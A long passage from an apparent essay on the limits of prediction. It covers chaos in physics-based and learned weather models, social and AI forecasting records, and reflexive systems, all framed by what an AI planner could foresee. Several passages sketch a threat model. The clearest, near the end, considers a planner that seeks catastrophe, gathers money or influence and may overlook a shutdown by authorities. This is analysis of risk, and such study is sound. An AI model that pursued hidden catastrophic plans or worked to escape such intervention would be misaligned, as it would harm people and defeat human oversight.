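Weather is the best test of these ideas because forecasters find out every day whether they were right. According to Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), errors as large as those in today's forecasts double about once a day. If errors always grew at that rate, forecasters could predict the weather on any future date by measuring current conditions precisely enough.

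In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that finer measurements could not extend weather forecasts indefinitely, because the atmosphere contains motions of many sizes and the small ones change fastest. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in large storm systems take eight days to spoil a global forecast, that errors in features half that size take four days to spoil the forecast of the storm systems, and that each further halving of size also halves the time. A forecaster who measures smaller and smaller features gains 8 days, then 4, 2, 1 and so on, for a total that never exceeds 16 days.

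Later simulations showed that tiny errors grow first in thunderstorms and other areas of rising, condensing air, and completely change the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and outflowing air then carry the errors into the surroundings, where they grow into errors about whole weather systems. After about two weeks, they affect even the largest weather patterns on the planet. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this process, in which smaller errors grow faster.

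Selz and Craig estimated the limit with ICON, a physics-based weather model. They ran it with smaller and smaller differences in the starting state, and the prediction time levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. That figure depends on how much error they tolerated, and other simulations have given limits of 15 to 20 days or more.

Today's forecasts haven't reached this limit. The butterfly effect becomes the main source of error only when the uncertainty in the starting state falls to about a tenth of its present size. Until then, better measurements extend forecasts at nearly the full rate.

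### Simulators trained on past weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of fluid motion for each box, with approximate rules for clouds and other processes smaller than a box. A learned weather model usually contains no such equations. Its developers train a neural network on about 40 years of *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as its next input. GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, takes 40 six-hour steps to reach ten days.

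Learned models now outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures of skill, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), despite the risk of compounding error over such long chains of predictions. Leading forecasting centres have begun to use learned models operationally. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have an advantage for forecasts up to ten days ahead and that a trained network runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a conventional model.

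That speed would greatly help a planner's search, because a learned model could evaluate thousands of plans in the time a conventional model takes to evaluate one.

Some learned models also make forecasts that are too smooth. They are trained to minimize average error, so when a storm might pass north or south of a city, they tend to predict a weaker storm spread over both paths. This forecast may score well but is a poor guide for an official deciding whether to evacuate the city. Newer models such as GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, generate a set of distinct forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes.

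### Forecasts without the butterfly effect

A planner needs to predict what would happen if it took a given action. Meteorologists can test something close to this ability by running a model twice from almost identical starting states and watching how the forecasts diverge.

Selz and Craig (2023) tested an early learned weather model in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* and found that tiny starting errors didn't show the expected rapid growth. If that were true of the real atmosphere, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. The model behaved much more realistically when the starting errors were as large as those in real forecasts.

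Their 2026 study compared six learned models with ICON, using differences in starting conditions a thousandth the size of today's uncertainty. In the most detailed version of ICON, the variance of the wind across forecasts grew about 100,000-fold over the first 12 hours. The table shows which models produced fast early growth and the forecasting limit each model implied.

| Model | Fast early growth of tiny errors | Implied limit on forecasts |
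|---|---|---|
| ICON (physics-based) | Yes | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather | No | None |
| Aurora | No | None |
| FourCastNet | Weak | Unclear |
| GenCast | Weak | Unclear |
| NeuralGCM | Yes | About 17 days |
| GraphCast | Yes | About 15 days |

The fast error growth in the learned models was not a real butterfly effect. In ICON the errors grew where it was raining, but in the learned models they appeared as noise across the map. Much of this noise came from rounding errors in graphics processors, the chips that usually run these models. When Selz and Craig ran NeuralGCM on an ordinary processor, both the fast growth and the limit disappeared.

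The study used a single starting date and five runs per experiment. Its standard of comparison is also a simulation, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small change. Chen and colleagues tested four models that generate sets of forecasts, using the same starting date. Errors in large weather patterns grew realistically, but the models reproduced the fast growth at small scales poorly. The evidence for this weakness is clearest for one version of NeuralGCM, because at a scale of about 400 km the other three models began with so much spread that there was little room for more.

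Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, in which the starting errors are far larger. Their result is still a warning for planners, because models with similar forecasting skill predicted completely different effects from a tiny change, and this difference did not show up in the ordinary skill scores.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the missing effect and the good forecasts have the same cause. Reanalysis data leave out small, fast motions, so the network learns only their average influence on larger ones. Because it doesn't track the small motions, their rapidly growing errors don't spoil its forecasts.

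They tested this on a simple set of equations by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors. A network trained on all the variables at every time step did reproduce it, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

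The official versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time showed error growth more like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so compounding error could explain part of the difference.

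The researchers also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. One network reconstructed the weather usefully up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for its counterpart trained to forecast. Such reconstruction should be nearly impossible because friction and mixing erase information about past weather, just as a cup of tea at room temperature could have been either boiling or lukewarm two hours ago.

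This raises the possibility that learned models treat weather as a sequence that can run in either direction, without learning what drives it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because other tests show that the models have learned some of the atmosphere's dynamics. But accurate forecasts alone can't show how much they have learned. An astronomer with centuries of observations could predict where Mars will be next year by extending the pattern, without knowing the law of gravity, but couldn't use that pattern to work out where a new spacecraft would go.

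### Searching a simulator with hindsight

Learned models also make it easier to search for a starting state that leads to a particular outcome. A researcher can calculate how a small change to each input would alter the forecast, then adjust millions of inputs at once to bring the forecast closer to that outcome.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used this method to question the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used the weather that followed to search for the starting states from which GraphCast would have predicted it best. The ten-day forecast error fell by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases they searched over a longer period, and the forecasts remained useful for an average of 27.5 days.

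The changes to the starting states were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. On average, they strengthened a tropical circulation that other evidence suggests the reanalysis underestimates. Vonich and Hakim argued that large weather patterns are probably predictable for at least 30 days, and that small, fast-growing errors may have little effect on them. If so, learned models' lack of a butterfly effect may not be a serious fault.

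Even on this reading, a forecaster couldn't use these starting states, because finding them required knowing the weather that followed. The search may also have compensated for GraphCast's mistakes instead of correcting the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of this gap arose because Pangu-Weather couldn't use all the adjusted information.

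Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), casts more doubt on the 30-day claim. They left the starting state alone and fitted a small correction to GraphCast's internal weights for each of 36 dates, which reduced the error over ten days by 76%. Adjusting only the starting state reduced it by 79%, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. Since either change improves the forecast about equally, the improvement doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain about their earlier interpretation.

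They then tried to separate the two kinds of error by using Pangu-Weather as a check. The search could keep a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. The table shows how much the resulting states reduced the average error over ten days.

| How the search chose starting states | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Using GraphCast alone | 79% | 14% |
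| Requiring both models to improve | 31% | 21% |

The top row looks very much like model exploitation. The search found changes that worked well in the model it was using, but most of the benefit disappeared in another model. Requiring agreement between models reduced the apparent benefit in GraphCast but increased the benefit in Pangu-Weather. A planner could similarly reject plans that score well in only one of its models. This wouldn't catch errors that the models share, and these two were trained on the same reanalysis.

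Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, came closer to planning by choosing an outcome and searching for a starting state that would lead to it. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Using a learned model, they found small changes to the starting state that instead gave it a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. They found similar alternatives for four other hurricanes, to create examples of plausible disasters for emergency planners and insurers. The method has all the parts of a planner, including a goal, a search and a world model, but nobody can check whether the real Fiona would have turned with those changes.

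### Storms that the records don't contain

A learned model's average score can hide failures in rare situations. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models, but did poorly on the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

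Storms stronger than any in the training data are a harder test. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which learned models failed to forecast unprecedented extremes, including one that found physics-based models better at forecasting record-breaking weather. Physics-based models use equations of fluid motion that still hold in a record storm, though their approximate rules for clouds may not. Learned models can sometimes compensate when a storm is unprecedented in one region but the training data include similar storms from another.

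More recent results are better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) used 178 tropical cyclones to test three models that generate sets of forecasts. The two operational models had a larger advantage over the leading physics-based system near cyclones than worldwide. These results are consistent with the earlier failures. Cyclones are extreme weather, but forty years of records contain many of them, so a typical one resembles examples in the network's training data. A model can therefore improve its average over 178 cyclones and still fail on one that breaks a record.

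Rare failures cause more trouble for a planner than for a forecaster. If a model fails in 1% of weather situations, a forecaster will see a failure on three or four days a year. A planner that compares thousands of plans will run into failures constantly, and also risks model exploitation.

A planner's actions can also create situations that no historical record could contain. Suppose an engineer trains a network on fifty years of rainfall and water levels along a river that has never had a dam. The network might predict next week's floods well, but nothing in its training data shows what a dam would do. A model based on the equations of flowing water could at least represent the dam. The engineer could also build a small dam and measure its effects. This would give the network relevant data, but it would take time and reveal her plans.

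### Working with and around chaos

Chaos restricts fewer plans than the pinball example might suggest, because many physical processes reduce errors instead of amplifying them. Someone who misjudges the temperature of a fresh cup of tea by ten degrees can still predict that it will be at room temperature in a few hours. In the formula for error growth, such a process has a negative λ. Engineers build systems this way, with shock absorbers, thermostats and safety margins. AI Impacts notes that city planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly for a similar reason, since traffic flow can become chaotic. Among natural hazards, volcanoes usually show signs before they erupt, although earthquakes are harder to predict.

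Other plans need only statistics, which often remain predictable in a chaotic system. A wind farm developer, for example, can estimate the farm's yearly output from past records.

Past statistics are much less useful to a planner who wants to change the conditions that produced them. Someone proposing to alter the climate would need statistics for an atmosphere that nobody has observed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to simplified learned models that lacked some of a system's variables and failed to predict the system's response to an outside influence. They worry that climate simulators trained on similarly incomplete data could have the same weakness.

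Chaos can turn a planner's small push into a large effect, but it amplifies the planner's uncertainty at the same rate. If the planner pushes the system by u while the starting state is uncertain by δ, then after time t the push has grown to about ue<sup>λt</sup> and the uncertainty to about δe<sup>λt</sup>, so their ratio is still u/δ. Waiting therefore makes the effect larger but no easier to aim, and a single push has to be bigger than the initial uncertainty to produce a particular result. The changes that Vonich and Hakim found were about the same size as the uncertainty in the starting state, so nobody could have known which of them to make without hindsight.

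Repeated small corrections, like those that keep a broom balanced on a palm, are far more effective. A pinball launched exactly along the line between the centres of two disks would bounce back and forth forever, but in practice any error grows about fivefold per bounce and the ball soon escapes. If a device could measure the ball's path after every bounce and correct it to within 0.1 mm, the error would grow to only about 0.5 mm before the next correction, and the device could keep the ball bouncing for as long as it worked. Without corrections, a player with the same precision can predict only about three bounces.

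The device's model only has to be accurate one bounce ahead, but the device has to act quickly. If it waits for three bounces, the error reaches 12.5 mm and the correction has to be 25 times as large. After another bounce, the ball may have missed the disk.

People can influence the weather a little, for example by seeding clouds to make rain. AI Impacts points out that anyone trying to control it would have to adjust their actions every day as new errors grew.

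## Forecasting records: how predictable social events have proved

Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather by running their equations many times. Nobody has equations for an election or a marriage, so researchers judge how predictable social events are from how well people and programs have predicted them. Almost all of these forecasts are passive, so the records show how accurate the best models of society are when the forecaster doesn't try to change the outcome.

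### Separating ignorance from luck

A forecast can fail because the forecaster lacked the right data or method, or because the outcome depended on luck. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, separate the two with a simple model:

success = f(skill) + luck

"Skill" covers every stable quality that helps something succeed, such as how funny a video is and how many followers its poster has. The function f converts skill into expected success. Martin and colleagues score predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. If luck produced 40% of the variation, even a forecaster who knew f and skill exactly could not achieve an R² above 0.6.

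"Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems" (Martin et al., 2016) tested how well models could predict how often Twitter users would pass on a link, using only information available before it was posted. The models were trained on tweets from the first three weeks of February 2015 and tested on tweets from the last week, 852 million in all. Models using only facts about the link had an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the person posting it, such as the number of followers, gave about 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets of that person's earlier posts raised R² to 0.42, or 0.48 on the tweets with the most complete data. Other information helped little, so the best model left more than half of the variation unexplained.

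Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the remainder is luck, because that one fact about past retweets predicted almost as well as everything combined. They admit that the plateau doesn't prove this, since the data may have lacked something important, such as what else people were reading that hour.

To study the ceiling, they simulated a network of 7 million users and repeated each post's spread 1,000 times from identical starting conditions. When all posts were equally contagious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge reached an R² of about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% between posts, the ceiling fell to 0.60, probably because the more contagious posts spread further and less predictably. Errors in the forecaster's estimate of contagiousness also lowered R². In one version, increasing the error from 20% to 30% cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. Twitter is more complicated than this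 simulated network, and a few enormous cascades can dominate R², so the exact figures deserve little weight.

In the MusicLab experiment (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts also reran a social process with real people. They sent visitors to separate copies of an online music market, each offering the same songs and showing how often earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded them. Different songs became hits in different copies. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the rest. Even someone who knew exactly how good each song was couldn't have predicted the hits.

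These results count against a plan that needs one particular video or song to succeed. A planner who can wait for early results has much better prospects. Martin and colleagues excluded forecasts made after a post had begun to spread, because early success tends to bring more success, which makes forecasting far easier. A campaign can therefore release twenty videos and spend its advertising budget on whichever one starts to spread.

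### Predicting individual lives

The Fragile Families Challenge was a 2017 competition to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, including their school grades and whether their household had suffered material hardship. Competitors received data on each child from birth to age nine, taken from a study in which researchers interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), all 160 submitted models performed poorly. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) puts the best R² at around 0.2 for several outcomes. The winners did only modestly better than a regression with four variables that an expert had picked.

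*Predictability of Complex Systems* attributes part of the failure to the long gap between the data and the outcomes, during which a family may suffer unrecorded shocks. The teams also made very similar errors, which suggests that a different algorithm would not have helped much.

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) checked this by predicting 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

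Complex models added little even where prediction worked. A one-variable regression came within 0.01 of the chosen model's R² for the median outcome, and within 0.06 for the median outcome among the most predictable tenth. For height, predictions based only on the child's sex and height relative to other children at age nine were nearly as accurate as the best model's. The results are provisional because Cantrell and colleagues used half of the families and plan to repeat the analysis on the other half. They also left out some newer methods.

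Forecasts for a whole city can be very accurate even when forecasts for individual children have an R² of 0.03, because individual luck averages out. The study found a small effect of this kind in outcomes that combined several survey questions, which had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the others. A plan that depends on the average behaviour of thousands of customers therefore needs a less detailed model than a plan that depends on one official's behaviour.

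Having the right data can matter more than having a lot of it. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. Some models used a survey of 1,382 people, and others used government records covering about 6 million. The competition scored the models by F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted.

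| | Best model using the survey | Best model using government records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predicted births that happened | 91% | 55% |
| Share of actual births that the model predicted | 66% | 64% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Births were more common among the people surveyed, which makes the F1 scores hard to compare. But when the researchers tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller error. Unlike the records, the survey included whether and when people intended to have children, and a model using only this information reached an F1 of 0.64. A language model and another advanced system trained on the records did no better than older methods.

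The ceilings come from a simulation of luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. The simulation leaves out other luck, such as meeting a partner, so the real ceilings are probably lower. Even so, Sivak and colleagues think imperfect data and methods may explain part of the gap.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to claims about ceilings on prediction in general. An error is irreducible only relative to the information a forecaster has, and nobody can know whether more information would reduce it. In the Dutch results, accuracy with the government records barely improved beyond about 100,000 people, and a researcher with no other data might have mistaken that plateau for the limit. An AI system that reads people's messages could also learn intentions that appear in no official record. Low scores in these studies are good evidence of what forecasters can do with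 such data, but much weaker evidence of what any planner could ever do.

### How ForecastBench scores a forecaster

Studies of life outcomes test models that find patterns in tables of data. AI systems built on language models can also read the news and reason about a single event, as human forecasters do. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares these systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

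Each round has 500 questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A program uses databases to generate half of them, such as whether an economic statistic will rise by a certain date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate their probabilities. Forecasters see the market price, or the website's estimate, as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens means traders think its probability is about 36%.

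The basic measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.09. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty, since some forecasters may get easier questions. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date.

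In 57 market questions from their round, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market price 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds back the market's average score over all the market questions, 0.0769 in August 2026, to get 0.0596. Finally, it converts this into a "Brier Index" that rises with accuracy:

100 × (1 − √0.0596) ≈ 75.6

On this scale, always answering 50% on unadjusted questions scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

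### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had overall scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Cassi's system also became the first from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models.

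Calling Cassi's system and the superforecasters "indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than calling them equally accurate. A test that assumed equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so a difference like the one observed would be unsurprising if the two were equal. A small sample can give the same result even when one side is better. The institute says that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

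Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticized the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, while developers have kept improving their systems. The two sides therefore answered different questions, and the comparison depends on the adjustment for their difficulty. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, though they normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers, and experiments have found that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable over time and has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

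Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems are copying market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, measures how much forecasters add beyond the market price. The table shows scores on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple AI systems, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
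| The same systems, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Dominus tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because a few of so many forecasters would look good by luck.

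Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Those values deserve some weight because both forecasters were already the focus of the July dispute, so Dominus didn't pick them for their high scores. Both may well have a small advantage over the price, but the evidence isn't yet strong enough to rely on.

A good forecasting system can still fail to beat a market price, since the price already combines the judgment of many people. The first row of the table, where the simple systems had no price to start from, may matter more to a planner. There they did hardly better than answering 50% to everything. Someone with a secret plan would also have to forecast without a price, because nobody runs a market on whether such a plan will work. The simple systems lacked the search tools that stronger ones use, so 51.5 probably underestimates what a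 good system could do without a price.

### AI systems in open competition

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal online forecasting competition, avoids a frozen human baseline because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the cup that ended on September 5, 2026. No AI system had won before. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants could revise their forecasts, and those who stayed closest to the truth for longest earned the most points.

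The winner, Jeffrey Liang, says he built his system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. One four-month cup is too little evidence to tell whether good forecasting systems have become easy to build or luck has a large influence on the order at the top. The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best, and Good Judgment notes that Metaculus's professional forecasters have led AI systems by a large margin in its quarterly comparisons.

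Some AI forecasters have made money betting against market prices. FutureSearch, the company whose system came fifth, earned 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September. A developer at another company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, one of the best returns in the history of the market he used. These traders chose which questions to bet on, whereas entrants to ForecastBench are expected to answer nearly every question. The larger profit is also weak evidence of skill, because people hear about the most successful trader and not about the thousands who lost.

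Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting has held so far. However, a system that is still improving would also match people before surpassing them.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch (2026) looked for the causes of bad forecasts. They gave AI agents 1,417 questions from October 2025 that had since been settled, along with stored web pages that didn't reveal the answers. The best single agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131. A system that combined several methods, including averaging repeated forecasts and correcting known biases, scored 0.119.

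Human experts then examined 130 of the single agent's worst forecasts and judged most of them reasonable given the information available, but found serious errors of judgment in 24. The errors in understanding the world mostly concerned what political and business leaders wanted and whether they would do what they had said. For example, the agent gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university staff would hold a long strike, because their union's president had said there would be "no going back". The strike didn't happen, and the combined system had given it a 30% chance because negotiations were progressing and the union usually allowed the government more time.

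A political plan depends on these judgments about leaders. The examples also suggest that some of the remaining error can be reduced, because the combined system did better with access to the same pages.

### How much better forecasts could become

Daniel Reeves, a coauthor of a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks that forecasters may already be near the limit of accuracy. Scott Alexander describes and disputes his argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). In the study, the typical error of prediction markets was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models on sports and 6% smaller on film revenues. For American football games between a strong team and a weak one, a prediction market had a typical error of 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for a model that used only the teams' win-loss records and which team was playing at home.

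Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, by capping salaries and giving weak teams the first choice of new players. Measured by Brier score, the best football forecasts beat answering 50% every time by only 0.04, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13. He is right that we can learn little from football about how accurately world events could be forecast. But part of the 0.13 margin comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, and the margin doesn't show how much better than the professionals a forecaster could do.

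Alexander then makes three guesses about how good the best possible AI forecaster would be, each time assuming that its lead over people will resemble some earlier advance. On his scale, the average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35, Samotsvety (a team of highly successful forecasters) 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. The last column shows the average probability the AI forecaster would give to events that do happen and have a 50% probability in a market of skilled forecasters.

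| Assumed lead over the best people | Score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| As large as prediction markets' lead over simple models in 2010 | 56 | 54% |
| As large as Samotsvety's lead over earlier professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Comparable to chess programs' lead over the best players | 85 | 62% |

Gains of 4 to 12 percentage points would help a planner more than they seem to. Suppose a market gives many events a 50% chance, and a well-calibrated AI forecaster can sort them into a likelier half and a less likely half. To give an average of 54% to the events that end up happening, the forecaster must give 64% to the likelier half and 36% to the rest. To give them an average of 62%, it must give about 74% and 26%. A plan with five independent steps, each given 50% by the market, succeeds 3% of the time. If the planner could always find steps from the likelier half, the plan would succeed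 11% of the time with a 4-point gain, the lowest guess, and 23% of the time with a 12-point gain, the highest. This assumes that the planner forecasts the effects of its own actions as well as it forecasts other events, which these records don't test.

The guesses are very speculative. Nothing about the 2010 markets or chess determines how predictable politics is, and each guess assumes the size of the gain it is supposed to estimate. The scale is also uncertain, since Alexander estimated several of its reference points with rough calculations and help from an AI system. He gives Samotsvety a 50, based on the team's own account of its record, although a reviewer suggested that 40 was more realistic. With 40, Samotsvety's lead over the professionals shrinks from 15 points to 5, and the second guess falls from 65 to 45, below the 50 he gave Samotsvety. The third guess adds three times this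 lead, so the addition would fall from 45 points to 15.

Alexander puts the chance that AI systems will far surpass the best people at about 70%. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence either way.

### Accelerating growth and sudden breaks

Greater general ability can make some forecasts worse. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute tested up to 30 language models on quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop. They ranked the models' general ability by scores on standard tests and compared this ranking with the accuracy of the models' forecasts. In the table, +1 would mean that a more able model always forecasts better, and −1 that it always forecasts worse.

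| What the models forecast | Correlation between ability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that grow exponentially until an intervention | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with a similar break | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

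The more able models detected the accelerating trend and extrapolated it further. Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 weekly cases and doubles every week. A model that continues the trend predicts 102,400 cases in week ten. If the government intervenes in week five and only 500 people fall ill in week ten, a cruder model's prediction of 5,000 would be much closer. When growth is steady rather than accelerating, a model that misses the break makes a smaller error.

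The models forecast a range of values, and the error was mainly at the top of the range. More able models raised their high estimates without lowering their low ones. Their forecasts often noted the risk that a trend would end. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but still extrapolated the trend. Its central estimates were about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented solved the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

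Yes-or-no questions hide this weakness. In the outbreak example, both models would correctly predict that cases in week ten will probably exceed 400. In a strategy-game test, more able models did better on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) but worse at giving ranges for the same game many turns ahead (−0.42). ForecastBench's questions are all yes-or-no, so a high rank there doesn't rule out very large errors of this kind.

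The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because each contained a break, so these series can't show how often such errors occur. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season from 1928 to 1962, mild or severe. In most of these tests, the researchers also set reasoning models to reason as little as possible. The limited reasoning doesn't seem to explain the result, since the effect in the strategy game was stronger among models that reasoned more.

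A planner who wanted to cause a catastrophe would have particular reason to worry about breaks in trends. Its plan might rely on something that grows quickly, such as money or influence, until people notice and intervene. The growth would provide plenty of data for its world model, but the intervention may happen only once. Suppose the authorities have a 1% chance each week of shutting down an operation. A forecaster who always gives this a 0% chance is right in 99 weeks out of 100, and its average Brier score is only 0.0001 worse than that of a forecaster who correctly says 1%. Over a year, though, the chance of a shutdown is 41%, so a planner with an excellent forecasting record could still overlook the event most likely to stop it.

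Such overconfidence would make a catastrophic plan more likely to fail, but it would not necessarily make people safer. A system that underestimates the chance of intervention may attempt plans that a better forecaster would abandon, and even a failed attempt can do great damage.

### Forecasts many years ahead

Most evidence about skilled forecasting comes from forecasts made less than a year ahead. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Skill can therefore extend the useful horizon considerably, at least within a year. The evidence for AI systems covers even shorter periods. The Metaculus Cup has a four-month horizon, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*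 points out that the ForecastBench questions settled so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

In a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

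This tie and the Fragile Families finding that complex models barely beat simple ones six years ahead are both consistent with a low ceiling on prediction, but neither is strong evidence for it. Two groups can also tie because they are equally skilled or make the same mistakes, and 38 questions are too few to detect a modest difference. A better test would follow the same forecasters on the same kinds of questions at one month, one year and five years, and measure how quickly their lead over a simple rule shrinks.

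A ten-year forecast that an AI system makes today can't be scored until 2036. Testing on past events would be quicker, but a model can't truly forecast events that it has already read about. Liptay and colleagues saw signs of this problem even over a few months, when a newer model seemed to use knowledge from after the date of their questions. A fair ten-year test on past events would need a model trained only on text from before 2016, when far less text was available and language models were much weaker. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks that human judgment still has an advantage in forecasts that span years, but nobody has tested this rigorously.

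## Systems that change in response to predictions and plans

A reflexive system is one whose members change their behaviour in response to predictions or plans about them. People act on forecasts about themselves, and they react to new policies and to plans they merely suspect. The weather isn't reflexive, because a forecast doesn't change it. A planner in a reflexive system has to predict how people will respond to what it does.

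In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In one of his examples, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail sends depositors to withdraw their money, the bank can't pay them all at once, and it fails. Forecasts can also make themselves false. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which drivers then fill.

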